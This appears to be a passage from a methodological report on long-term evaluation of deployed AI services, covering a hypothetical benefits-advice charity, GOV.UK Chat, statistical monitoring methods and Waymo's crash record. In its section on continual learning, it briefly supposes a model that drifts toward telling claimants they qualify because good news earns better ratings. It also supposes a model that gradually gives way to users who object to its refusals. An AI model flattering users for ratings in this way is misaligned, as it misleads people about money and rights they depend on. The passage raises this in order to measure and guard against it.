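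Following a named service shows what users actually get, but it mixes together many possible causes of any change. Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90% in the latest. Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that, since the first prototype, the team has moved the service to new hosting and Anthropic's models, reworked the search for relevant pages, rewritten the instructions and added safety filters. GDS credits both its own work and better models, but two scores cannot show how much each contributed. The users also differed between pilots, with 10,136 people trying a web version in the first and 641 using a test version of an iPhone app in the second.

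A study can also follow the whole workplace. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* describes a system for detecting diabetic eye disease that matched specialists in a large study of past cases but failed in clinics in Thailand, where poor lighting and slow internet connections caused it to reject images or time out. Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu (2025), in *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems*, argue that trials should therefore treat the users, the interface and the workflow as parts of the system, and judge the whole by results such as patient outcomes. They accept that researchers may be unable to separate each part's contribution, and think it unnecessary to do so. Judging the whole may be enough for deciding whether to keep a system, but the charity also has to decide what to repair, and a bad model update needs a different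 remedy from advisers who have stopped checking answers.

The last option is to follow a group of people, whichever tools they use. The charity could ask the same claimants every few months whether they had received the money they were due. This would catch harm that appears long after a conversation, including harm to people who stopped using the assistant. But claimants also get advice from relatives and other chatbots, so the charity could rarely trace a result to its own service.

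The charity chooses to follow the service, including the handover to advisers, and logs the date of every change to the model, instructions, guidance and staffing. The log will miss some model changes because, as Chishti (2026) points out in *Test Before You Deploy*, providers keep changing hosted models without changing the version name.

### The objection that models change too fast

Developers may replace a model before a long study of it ends. Participants in workshops held by Rao and colleagues for NIST named "adapting to rapid releases from vendors" as an obstacle to monitoring. A team that began following GPT-4's June 2023 version that summer would have reported in 2025 on a model few people still chose. The same budget could have paid for a quick test of every major release in between, giving buyers each result while it was still useful. A late result could also do harm if a hospital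 took reassuring findings about an old model as evidence about its successor.

This is a good argument against spending two years studying one version, but a much weaker one against following a service, because services, institutions and users outlast versions. GDS built GOV.UK Chat so that it could switch to new models as they appeared. The charity's offices, many of its claimants and most benefit rules will probably outlast several models too. Some of the charity's most important questions arise only because models change, such as whether each update keeps the improvements of the last one. Quick tests of each release could answer that if somebody ran them the same way every time, but they would then amount to a long-term study.

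Medical researchers also have study designs that allow treatments to change during a study. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* proposes adaptive platform trials, among other approaches, for medical AI. In these trials, researchers add and drop treatments under a single ongoing protocol. Rosenthal and colleagues note that adaptive designs are more than 30 years old, so regulators would not have to create new processes to allow them.

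The reply fails when the question is about a particular version, especially if the failure is rare. Brecker, Lins and colleagues (2025), in *AI Impermanence*, interviewed a data scientist who described a system that detected illnesses from people's steps. It did well in testing but later, in use, failed on someone whose rare illness changed their movements in an unfamiliar way. The developers at first suspected a faulty device. A version used for only four months may be replaced before anyone notices such a fault. If two years of data from six versions were pooled, the average would not describe any single version.

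Two years of good results are also weak evidence about next year's model, because a new version can lose some abilities that older ones had. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) found such losses in models that judge whether search results are relevant. The losses were often worst at major generational changes.

A service can also change so much that it needs a new baseline. If the charity's assistant began filling in claim forms, its past error rate for answering questions would not cover the main risk.

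### Systems that remember or keep learning

An assistant with a memory has no fixed version to test, because it stores details from earlier conversations and uses them in later ones. Its weights stay the same, but two claimants who ask the same question can get different answers, and so can one claimant who asks it in March and again in September. A tester with a new account sees only how the assistant behaves with an empty memory. The charity could create 20 test accounts with invented histories and restore each history before every test, so that earlier tests don't affect later ones.

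Continual learning is harder to deal with because the weights change during use. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) explains that an operator can delete a harmful document from a system's stored files, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from its weights. In one of its scenarios, users object when a model refuses requests, many for legitimate reasons, and the model gradually learns to give way. An assistant that learned from claimants' ratings might similarly drift towards telling people that they qualify, since good news probably earns better ratings. Researchers would have no release date separating "before" from "after", and the model could also learn from their test questions.

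A study of such a system would have to save copies of the weights on fixed dates and test those copies with learning switched off. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also suggests logging what a model has learned, and retesting it once it has changed by a set amount from the version that was tested. It concedes that none of these ideas is fully developed. It also wrote in January 2026 that continual learning at scale had not yet reached the leading models. The experts Brecker and colleagues interviewed in 2022 said most organisations avoided even occasional retraining because they feared unwanted changes. Memory is probably the more common problem, and the charity can rule out continual learning by requiring its supplier to keep it switched off.

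### Measuring safety, fairness and accountability

Researchers find it hard to turn ethical principles into something they can check. *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (Bürger, Besouw and colleagues, 2026) reports that this ranked first among the challenges in a survey before a 2025 workshop for 29 specialists. The Government Digital Service has six criteria for GOV.UK Chat: answers should stick to the guidance, address the question, be factually accurate, be complete, be consistent, and avoid inappropriate or inaccurate content that could damage the government's reputation. The charity could use most of these, but they don't compare groups of users or cover what happens to a person who received bad advice.

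For safety, the charity counts serious errors, meaning answers that could make a claimant lose money, miss a deadline or lose a right of appeal. Experienced advisers score 600 answers a month without knowing who or what wrote them. The number of answers a study needs depends on how rare the errors are. The threshold is the human advisers' serious error rate before the launch, which was 3%, because the assistant should not be more dangerous than the help it replaces.

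To assess fairness, the charity compares the rate of serious errors in replies to English messages with the rate in replies to messages in other languages. Half the reviewed answers come from each group, since a random sample might contain very few from the second. The charity allows a gap of at most 1.5 percentage points over six months. Vadlamani and colleagues mention an existing standard, the four-fifths rule from American employment guidelines, under which a hiring rate for one group below 80% of the rate for the most successful group suggests discrimination. That rule would be a bad choice here because it can miss a large difference in errors. If 95% of people writing in English and 80% of the others got correct answers, the ratio would be 84% and the assistant would pass, although the second group received wrong answers four times as often.

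Accountability requires records. In California, counties must send food-assistance applicants a notice explaining the legal basis for each decision, and the state publishes rulings on appeals. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) describes a system, built using these rulings, that checks whether decisions were lawful. The rulings cover only people who appealed, who may be better informed than other applicants. An advice assistant issues no formal decisions, so the charity must keep its own records. It stores each answer with the model version and the guidance behind it. It then measures the share of confirmed serious errors for which staff contact the claimant and correct the advice within ten working days, with a threshold of 95%.

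The charity writes down all these limits before it sees any results, so that it isn't tempted to choose ones the assistant happened to meet. In *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026), Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, recommend setting thresholds according to each application's risks and warn against universal cut-offs. Rao and colleagues report that participants in the NIST workshops also wanted agreement on which deviations from the baseline would trigger a review.

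The thresholds stay fixed, but the correct answers change because benefit rates change every year. Reviewers must therefore judge each answer by the rules in force on the day the assistant gave it. If the charity later adopts a stricter definition of fairness, it should report the new measure alongside the old one, or the change of definition will look like a change in the assistant.

### The baseline, and judges who become stricter

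For the first three months, the assistant drafts an answer to every question, but its answers stay hidden and only the advisers reply to claimants. Engineers call this a shadow deployment, and *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends it for high-risk uses. It gives the charity a baseline for both the advisers and the assistant on the same questions, with no risk to claimants. But because nobody responds to the assistant's answers, the charity can compare only first replies, not longer conversations.

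A baseline is useful only if later reviewers apply the same standard, and there is strong evidence that people's standards rise over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and pick the better one, call a tie or vote that both are bad. They analysed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. It rose in all 14 pairs that people judged often in both 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Individual voters grew harsher over time, and later newcomers started out harsher than earlier ones.

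The rise persisted when Chen and colleagues controlled for the prompts' language, topic and difficulty, and when they looked only at easy English prompts, so harder questions don't seem to explain it. Choices between the two answers were steadier. The stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed about the same throughout 2024, although it had fallen in 2023, when there was little data. These voters were members of the public with no scoring guide, so trained reviewers may well drift less.

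The same problem may have affected GOV.UK Chat. Nearly 70% of users called the prototype useful in 2023, and 73% said the same in the app pilot, after a large gain in accuracy. Rising expectations could explain why the share rose so little, but so could chance, because the app survey had only 45 responses and a margin of error of about 13 points either way.

Chen and colleagues estimated the monthly drift from other models' votes and subtracted it, which cut the average rise for a frozen model from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. The charity makes a similar correction by mixing 100 stored answers from the baseline into each month's batch, unmarked. Suppose reviewers called 90% of these answers acceptable at the start but only 84% a year later. If they then call 88% of the assistant's new answers acceptable, the raw score has dropped two points, but the new answers are four points better than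 the old ones by the reviewers' current standard.

### How often to measure

The right interval between tests depends on how fast what is being measured can change. *GardenBench* is a small set of tests that its developers run on language models every day. *GardenBench* (2026) recorded a slight fall in GPT-5.6 Sol's performance between 26 and 27 July, and on 29 July OpenAI announced that it had changed the model after release. A monthly test could have missed the fall or left its date unknown. But scores vary by chance from day to day, so one small fall is weak evidence that the two events are linked.

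Daily human review would be far too expensive, so the charity uses several intervals. A computer sends the assistant 400 fixed questions every day, reviewers score answers monthly, and staff compare language groups every six months. Participants at the NIST workshops asked whether tests should follow a calendar or respond to events. The charity needs both, because an update can arrive the day after a scheduled test. Two years is also long enough to see each calendar month twice, including the rush of questions when benefit rates change. HM Treasury's *Magenta Book*, the British government's guide to evaluation, includes a question about whether changes last after an intervention, which one quarter of good results cannot show.

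### Finding out what caused a change

Frontier Economics' *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2024), written for the British government, tells evaluators to consider experiments first and rule out those that are not feasible. For a model update, the simplest experiment is to give the old and new versions the same questions at the same time. Season and subject then affect both equally. *RADE* (2026) recommends testing every update on a permanent set of questions and a fresh set, and proposes a simple measure of change:

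D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)]

Here g is the kind of outcome a version produces for question x, such as an answer or a referral to a person, and D is the probability that the two versions produce different kinds of outcome. Suppose that, of the 400 fixed questions, the charity's new version sends an adviser 14 that the old one answered, and answers 10 that the old one sent on. The share of questions answered falls by only one point, but D is 24/400, or 6%. Some of the 24 changes may be improvements, so advisers have to read them. D doesn't count a right answer that becomes a wrong one, because both are answers, so the charity also scores correctness. Chishti reports early evidence that tests aimed at particular risks can find failures that overall scores miss.

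Running versions side by side can still mislead. The permanent questions come from people who were used to the old version, and Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues note that users change their prompts as they gain experience. An old version that still uses last year's guidance will also look worse than it was. The charity could avoid the first problem by assigning live users to versions at random. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) describes a randomised trial with benefits caseworkers in which accurate chatbots helped with factual questions.

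The charity staggers the launch, switching on the assistant in six of the 24 offices, in random order, in each of months 4, 6, 8 and 10. Suppose serious errors fall from 3.0% to 2.0% in the first six offices, and from 3.0% to 2.6% in the offices still waiting because the government has published clearer guidance. The assistant's effect is then about 0.6 percentage points, whereas a simple before-and-after comparison would have put it at 1.0.

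This calculation assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the assistant. The order is random because, if the keenest offices had volunteered to go first, the charity could have mistaken their enthusiasm for the assistant's effect. Six offices can still differ from the rest by chance, and advisers who have used the assistant may pass on what they learn to colleagues in other offices. A staggered launch also provides no comparison group for a supplier's update that reaches every office on the same day.

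For changes that reach everyone at once, the charity can use an interrupted time series, which compares the trend before a dated change with the trend after it. In its basic form, the analyst fits this equation to the monthly results:

error rate in month t = a + b·t + c·A + d·(t − T)·A

T is the month of the change, and A is 0 before it and 1 from then on. b is the old trend, c is the sudden jump, and d is the change in slope. Suppose errors start at 3.0%, fall by 0.05 points a month, and stand at 1.9% when an update arrives in month 12. Under the old trend they would have been 2.4%, so the update coincided with an estimated sudden drop of 0.5 points. Without this correction, the charity could easily credit the update with a decline that was already under way. Even if the update had no effect, the average for the following 12 months would have been 0.6 points lower than for the previous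 12, because errors were already falling.

The method fails when something else happens at the same time as the change being studied. The grocery service Instacart used a model to suggest replacements for products that were out of stock. Brecker and colleagues report that the model's accuracy fell from 93% to 61% in March 2020 because customers' habits changed suddenly as the pandemic began. If Instacart had updated the model that week, the fall would have looked like an effect of the update in an interrupted time series. Comparison with a second series that the update could not affect, such as errors on the charity's telephone line, offers some protection against this mistake. The method also needs a known date for the change and enough months of data on either side, so it does not suit systems whose suppliers make unannounced changes every few weeks.

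### The protocol on one page

The charity also needs a rule for stopping. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* suggests limited rollouts with stopping criteria set in advance. Suspending the assistant is a separate decision from ending the study, because results from the months after a suspension can show whether the repair worked. The charity requires a second sample before it suspends the assistant over a monthly score, since a team that checks 24 times will sometimes see a bad month by chance. The limits in the table are illustrative, and a real service would need to set its own.

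| Part of the plan | Illustrative two-year protocol for a benefits-advice assistant |
|---|---|
| Unit | The service in 24 offices: model, instructions, guidance and handover to advisers, with a dated log of changes. Learning from use stays switched off. |
| Safety | Serious errors in no more than 3% of answers, the advisers' own rate at baseline |
| Fairness | A gap in serious errors of no more than 1.5 percentage points between messages in English and in other languages, over six months |
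| Accountability | Staff contact the claimant and correct the advice within ten working days in 95% of confirmed serious errors |
| Schedule | Months 1 to 3: shadow deployment. Months 4, 6, 8 and 10: six more offices start. Throughout: 400 fixed questions daily and 600 reviewed answers monthly. |
| Comparison | At launch: offices still waiting. At each known update: old and new versions side by side for four weeks. For other dated changes: interrupted time series, with the telephone line as a second series. For reviewers: 100 stored baseline answers a month. |
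| Delaying an update | Advisers read every changed outcome first if more than 5% of the fixed questions change outcome |
| Suspending the assistant | Serious errors exceed 6% in a monthly sample and in a second sample within a week, or one repeated error makes five claimants miss a deadline |
| Ending the study | After 24 months, or earlier if the charity closes the service. A new model does not end it. The charity publishes the results in every case. |

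## How much observation is enough

The advice charity's reviewers score 600 answers a month, or 14,400 over two years. Whether that is enough depends on how rare the failure is and what the charity wants to claim about it. Showing that a failure almost never happens requires a different calculation from showing that it has become more common, and both tend to require more scored answers than people expect.

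### When nothing has gone wrong yet

Suppose the charity fears one especially bad error, which is telling a claimant to ignore a hearing that could end in eviction. Reviewers have checked n answers and found no such error. If the true error rate is p and each answer is an independent trial, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

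(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. After 14,400 clean answers, the charity could put the upper bound at 3/14,400, or about 1 in 4,800. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 clean answers, which would take more than four years at 600 a month.

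The 95% means that a system whose true rate was at the bound would produce such a clean record only one time in 20. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below the bound. The test also fails many systems that meet the requirement. An assistant with a true rate of 1 in 20,000, half the permitted rate, would get through 30,000 answers without an error only 22% of the time. If the charity's plan allows for one error, the bound becomes about 4.7/n and the number of answers needed rises to about 47,000.

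The rule assumes that the trials are independent. If the charity asked the same question 30,000 times, it would learn about only one question. Real use falls between these two cases. Suppose 3,000 claimants ask ten questions each, and the answers to any one claimant tend to go wrong together. A standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of answers per person and ρ is the correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.1, the 30,000 answers are equivalent to about 15,800 independent ones, and the bound rises to 1 in 5,300. A shared cause, such as the San Francisco power cut that made many Waymo cars ask for help at once, can reduce the effective sample size even further.

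The system must also stay the same, and the observed use must be representative. Thirty thousand English answers with no error found are weak evidence of how the assistant will answer in Polish, or after its supplier changes the model. Finally, reviewers must recognise the error when they see it. If they catch only 60% of such errors, the bound is 5/n instead of 3/n.

### Detecting a rise

Now suppose a less serious error occurs in 1% of answers and the charity wants to know if the rate has doubled. It has to choose how often it will accept a false alarm, usually 5% of the time, and how often it wants to detect a real doubling. Statisticians call the second figure power, and 80% is a common choice. The number of cases needed in each period is then approximately:

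n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level, and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power. For a rise from 1% to 2%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300 cases in each period. The charity would need almost four months of answers from before the change and almost four months from after it, and claimants would be getting twice as many errors throughout the second period.

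Smaller rises take many more cases to detect. Detecting a rise from 1% to 1.5% takes about 7,700 cases in each period. For rare errors, the number of cases needed in each period to detect a doubling is roughly 24 divided by the starting rate, so detecting a rise from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 takes about 235,000.

The charity's fairness test is slightly too small. Over six months, reviewers score 1,800 answers to messages in English and 1,800 to messages in other languages. If the true rates of serious error were 3.0% and 4.5%, a test at the 5% level would detect the difference only about two-thirds of the time. To detect it 80% of the time, reviewers would need about 2,500 answers per group, which would take between eight and nine months.

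Dolin and colleagues propose a more practical test for medical AI, in which a team decides beforehand how large a decline in performance it can tolerate, then tests whether the actual decline is larger. This avoids alarms over trivial changes but needs more data than testing for any decline at all. If errors rose from 1% to 2%, a one-sided test for any rise would need about 1,800 cases in each period, while a test for a rise of more than half a percentage point would need about 7,300. Because an average can hide a decline in one group, each group that matters needs a large enough sample of its own.

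### Testing every week

A 5% false-alarm rate is reasonable for a single test, but a team that repeats the test every week for a year has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95^52) and should expect two or three. This assumes that the 52 tests are independent and nothing has changed. If the team instead reanalyses all the data so far each week, the tests overlap and the chance is lower, but still about one in three.

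The simplest correction divides the 5% among the 52 tests, so that each has a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%. Each test would then need about 2.2 times as many cases for the same power. Medical trials often use a group sequential design instead, in which researchers fix the number of looks in advance and require very strong evidence at the early ones. In one common version with four looks, the result must be at least 4.05 standard errors from zero at the first look, then 2.86, 2.34 and 2.02 at the next three. The overall false-alarm rate stays at 5%, and the maximum sample is only slightly larger than for a single test.

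A running score works better for a service with no planned end. Suppose the charity knows from a long baseline that the error rate is 1% and wants an alarm if it reaches 2%. The score starts at 1. Each error multiplies it by 2 (0.02/0.01), and each correct answer multiplies it by about 0.99 (0.98/0.99). The alarm sounds if the score reaches 20.

While the true rate stays at 1%, the average multiplier is 0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × (0.98/0.99), which equals 1. The score then behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game, where the chance of ever turning £1 into £20 is at most 1 in 20. The charity can therefore check the score after every answer, for as long as it likes, and the chance of ever getting a false alarm stays at or below 5%. If the error rate were 2% from the start, the alarm would sound after about 800 answers on average. This is far below 2,300 mainly because the method treats the 1% baseline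 as known.

Good months push the running score close to zero, which makes it slow to react when the error rate changes. After 10,000 answers at the old rate, it would typically take more than 8,000 further answers at the new rate to trigger the alarm. The CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart fixes this by never letting the score fall below its starting value. But it loses the lifetime guarantee, because a CUSUM chart that runs for long enough will eventually raise a false alarm. Users therefore choose an alarm level that makes false alarms acceptably rare, such as one every few years. Hospitals use such charts to monitor medical AI.

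Monitoring many measures at once makes false alarms more likely, just as testing every week does. A charity that tracks ten kinds of error in four language groups has 40 chances of a false alarm each time it checks. Dolin and colleagues recommend methods that limit the expected share of false alarms among all alarms, which is less strict than trying to prevent every false alarm.

### How far a driverless car would have to drive

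Driverless cars are the best worked example of this arithmetic, because researchers can count both the crashes and the miles. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, asked how much driving would show that such cars were as safe as people. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. The probability R of completing one mile without a death was therefore 0.9999999891, and for a confidence level C of 95% the number of miles without a death is:

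n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R) = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999999891) ≈ 275 million

The rule of three gives the same figure, since 3 divided by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so 3.9 million miles would be enough for them.

The 275 million miles is a minimum because it assumes no deaths. Estimating a fatality rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20% would mean observing about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles. Showing with 80% power that the cars were 20% safer than human drivers would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock add that the human rate used for comparison also changes, and has fallen from 1.73 in 1994. They conclude that developers cannot prove safety by test-driving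 before release, and will also need simulation, pilot studies and rules that change as evidence arrives.

A commentator objected on the blog Driverless Future that the calculation should count fatal crashes rather than deaths, because one crash can kill several people and so deaths are not independent events. The objection is right but makes little difference. By the blog's figures, there were about 9% more deaths than fatal crashes, which would raise the 275 million miles to about 300 million.

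Fares from paying customers have since helped cover the cost of driving so many miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver in four metropolitan areas by the end of 2025. By Waymo's own count, it drove about 92 million more in those areas in the first half of 2026, which would have taken the imagined fleet of 100 cars more than four years. But Waymo drove these miles in public service, so they do not establish what a company can show before release.

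### Waymo's record

Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its crash data come from the reports that American operators must send to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The human benchmark comes from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the places where its cars drive most, and raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police.

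| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The intervals in the table are calculated from Waymo's rounded figures and treat the human rates as exact, so they may differ slightly from Waymo's own intervals. They account only for chance variation in Waymo's crashes, and an error in the benchmark could matter more. The last row is based on about three Waymo crashes, compared with the 58 that the benchmark predicts.

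Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for both Los Angeles and Atlanta, but the Atlanta record is still too short to show that its cars are safer than human drivers. In Los Angeles, the cars had no serious crashes in 67.1 million miles, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.045 per million miles, well below the human rate of 0.15. In Atlanta, they had none in 8.6 million miles, which gives an upper bound of 0.35, above the human rate of 0.22.

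Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it does not report deaths separately. For now it points to other evidence, including a reconstruction of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. In simulation, its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging, but simulating crashes that human drivers had cannot reveal new kinds of crash that the software might cause.

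Waymo produced these comparisons itself, using methods from its own peer-reviewed papers, though it publishes the mileage and crash lists for others to check. The best independent study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund. It started with 977 incidents that driverless-car operators had reported between July 2021 and December 2024. The researchers judged from each description whether a reasonable person would have told the police, and found that most incidents were too minor. Waymo's cars had 64 crashes that met the standard, or possibly did, in about 50 million driverless miles.

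Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. The ratio of the two rates is 0.32 (95% interval 0.25 to 0.40), so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. It was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but Waymo had only two crashes there. No Waymo crash killed anyone, but that proves very little because human drivers would have been in only about one fatal crash over the same distance.

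Teoh and colleagues note that earlier studies, using other methods, estimated the reduction at 64% for Google's original self-driving project and 55% for Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles. Waymo's system is therefore one of the few AI systems with broadly consistent safety results over several years.

### Objections to the comparison

The choice of human benchmark matters a great deal in San Francisco. Waymo compares its cars there with a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues found 1.27. Waymo's allowance for unreported crashes explains only a small part of the difference. Most of the rest probably comes from location, since Waymo's benchmark is weighted toward the dense streets where its cars drive, and Teoh and colleagues' IIHS benchmark covers the whole urban area. Waymo's approach seems fairer in principle, but it makes the result depend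 on a complicated adjustment. Even without that adjustment, Teoh and colleagues still found that Waymo's cars had 76% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco.

Another objection is that many of the cars are empty. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's recent miles in California carried no passenger, and an empty car has nobody inside to injure. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that, across several operators, empty cars explained about 42% of the apparent difference in how often crashes caused injury. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone involved, and that airbags deploy whether or not the car is occupied. The airbag point is a good one, because the reduction in airbag crashes is also 82%. Teoh and colleagues add that having fewer people at risk may be a real benefit,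 unless the empty cars add to traffic.

The crash descriptions are a weaker part of the evidence, because the operators write them. Jang had a language model read the descriptions and compared its answers with the recorded points of impact. According to those records, the automated car struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model's answer matched in only seven. Human readers may do better, but Teoh and colleagues relied on the same kind of text. Of the incidents they judged too minor to report, 16% involved police. If the same percentage of Waymo's 308 excluded driverless incidents belonged in the count, its crash rate would still be about 44% lower than that of human drivers.

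Some critics consider the average human too low a standard, because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo answers that it is measuring its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Teoh and colleagues consider comparisons with all drivers and with sober, attentive drivers legitimate. A study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, provides some evidence on a tougher standard. Waymo had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than people driving recent cars with modern safety features.

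A low crash rate also leaves out some harms. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), Phil Koopman, an automated-vehicle safety engineer, argues that it matters who bears the risk and whether a car drives negligently. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes an SUV that tried to drive around a Waymo on a freeway and hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. If nothing touched the Waymo, Waymo's comparison would not count such a crash even on a city street. The rule is consistent, because police data also leave out human drivers whose cars were not touched. But the comparison will not show whether driverless cars provoke more of these crashes than people do.

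There is now strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the cities where Waymo has driven most, because two teams with different methods and benchmarks both found large reductions. Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, considers the whole question open, and he is right about deaths and about companies other than Waymo.

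### What a software update does to old miles

Waymo's 271.3 million miles come from many versions of its software and several generations of vehicle. Strictly, the rule of three applies only to an unchanged system, so each update would restart the count. Waymo pools the miles because splitting them would leave too few for a comparison, and because researchers who study features such as automatic braking also pool data from different products. It says that recent miles make up a large share of the total and that it assesses each new release separately before using it.

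Pooling all the miles driven is reasonable for judging the service's overall effect so far, but it can hide a recent decline in safety. Suppose Waymo's cars had 0.6 injury crashes per million miles over the first 250 million miles and 1.5 over the last 21 million. The pooled rate would be 0.67, the same as Waymo reports. Nothing suggests this has happened, but the pooled rate cannot rule it out. Results by quarter or software version would show whether it had.

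How much an update matters depends on how fast the new miles accumulate. At the pace of early 2026, Waymo would drive 14 million miles in about four weeks. If there were no serious-injury crashes in those miles, they would be enough to put a new version's rate below the human benchmark. The 275 million miles needed for deaths would take about 18 months, and Waymo would probably have replaced the software by then. A team can also give old miles partial weight, as insurers do when they have little data on a new customer. If the old injury rate is 0.67, the new version's rate is 0.90 and the new data get a weight of one quarter, the combined estimate is 0.73. The weight is a judgement about how similar the two versions are, and the team should set it before seeing the new results.

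Updates meant to fix a fault need their own follow-up. Waymo's cars had illegally passed stopped school buses, and by 17 November 2025 the company had installed new software to prevent this. A year later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* says that most of the reported incidents happened after the fix. The update did not eliminate the fault, but it may have reduced it, because Waymo's mileage was growing quickly and incidents can increase even as the rate per mile falls. Waymo's recall filing mentioned no collisions, according to the same article, so the crash rate would not have revealed the problem.

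### Why chatbots have no equivalent of miles

Driving has an obvious unit of exposure, distance, and governments have estimated for decades how far people drive. Crashes are also hard to overlook, and American operators must report them. But the evidence is less complete than it could be, because no national rule requires operators to publish their mileage. Operators other than Waymo release little or none, so Teoh and colleagues could calculate crash rates only for Waymo. To include every operator, Jang had to compare the mix of crash types instead of rates.

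Chatbots lack most of these advantages. Counting conversations is a poor way to measure exposure because most conversations give a particular failure no chance to occur. The imaginary hospital chatbot described earlier handles 100,000 conversations a month, of which 1,000 are emergencies. To show that it misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 emergencies, the hospital would need 30,000 emergencies without a miss. That would take two and a half years and three million conversations, and somebody would have to identify every emergency among them. Citing all three million conversations as evidence would overstate the case, since only the 30,000 emergencies test for this failure.

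The use of agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, is even harder to measure. One task may involve three actions and another 3,000, so an agent could look safer per action while becoming more dangerous per task. A company could publish the number of tasks, actions and hours of unsupervised work, broken down by the kind of access the agent had. Without such figures, a list of incidents cannot show whether failures are becoming more or less common relative to use. Human error rates are often unavailable for comparison too, because few organisations record how often their employees delete the wrong file or send a private document to the wrong person.

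### Failures too rare to test for

Engineers faced an extreme version of this problem before modern AI. In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA examined software whose failure could crash an aircraft. A typical target for such software is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. By the rule of three, showing that software meets this target would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft. Butler and Finelli concluded that testing could not establish such low rates, and that building several versions of the software would not help, because nobody could show that the versions failed independently.

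Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year by a different route. Suppose an engineer starts by treating all failure rates as equally plausible for a system, then observes t hours without a failure. The probability of another s hours without one is t/(t + s). After 1,000 failure-free hours, the system has only a 50% chance of running another 1,000 without failing. For a 95% chance, the engineer would first need to observe 19,000 failure-free hours. Stronger claims require other evidence, such as a simple design or a mathematical proof about the software, and there is little of either for large language models.

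Popular AI services have the enormous amount of use that the aircraft engineers lacked. In mid-2025, ChatGPT handled 2.6 billion messages a day, so it took little more than a day to reach three billion. But someone has to judge whether each answer was a failure, and at one minute per message, one person would need about 5,700 years without a break to read three billion. An automated judge could screen them, but its finding no failures would mean little until people had measured what share of failures it misses. They may not have enough known examples of very rare failures to measure that.

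## Detecting that a model service has changed

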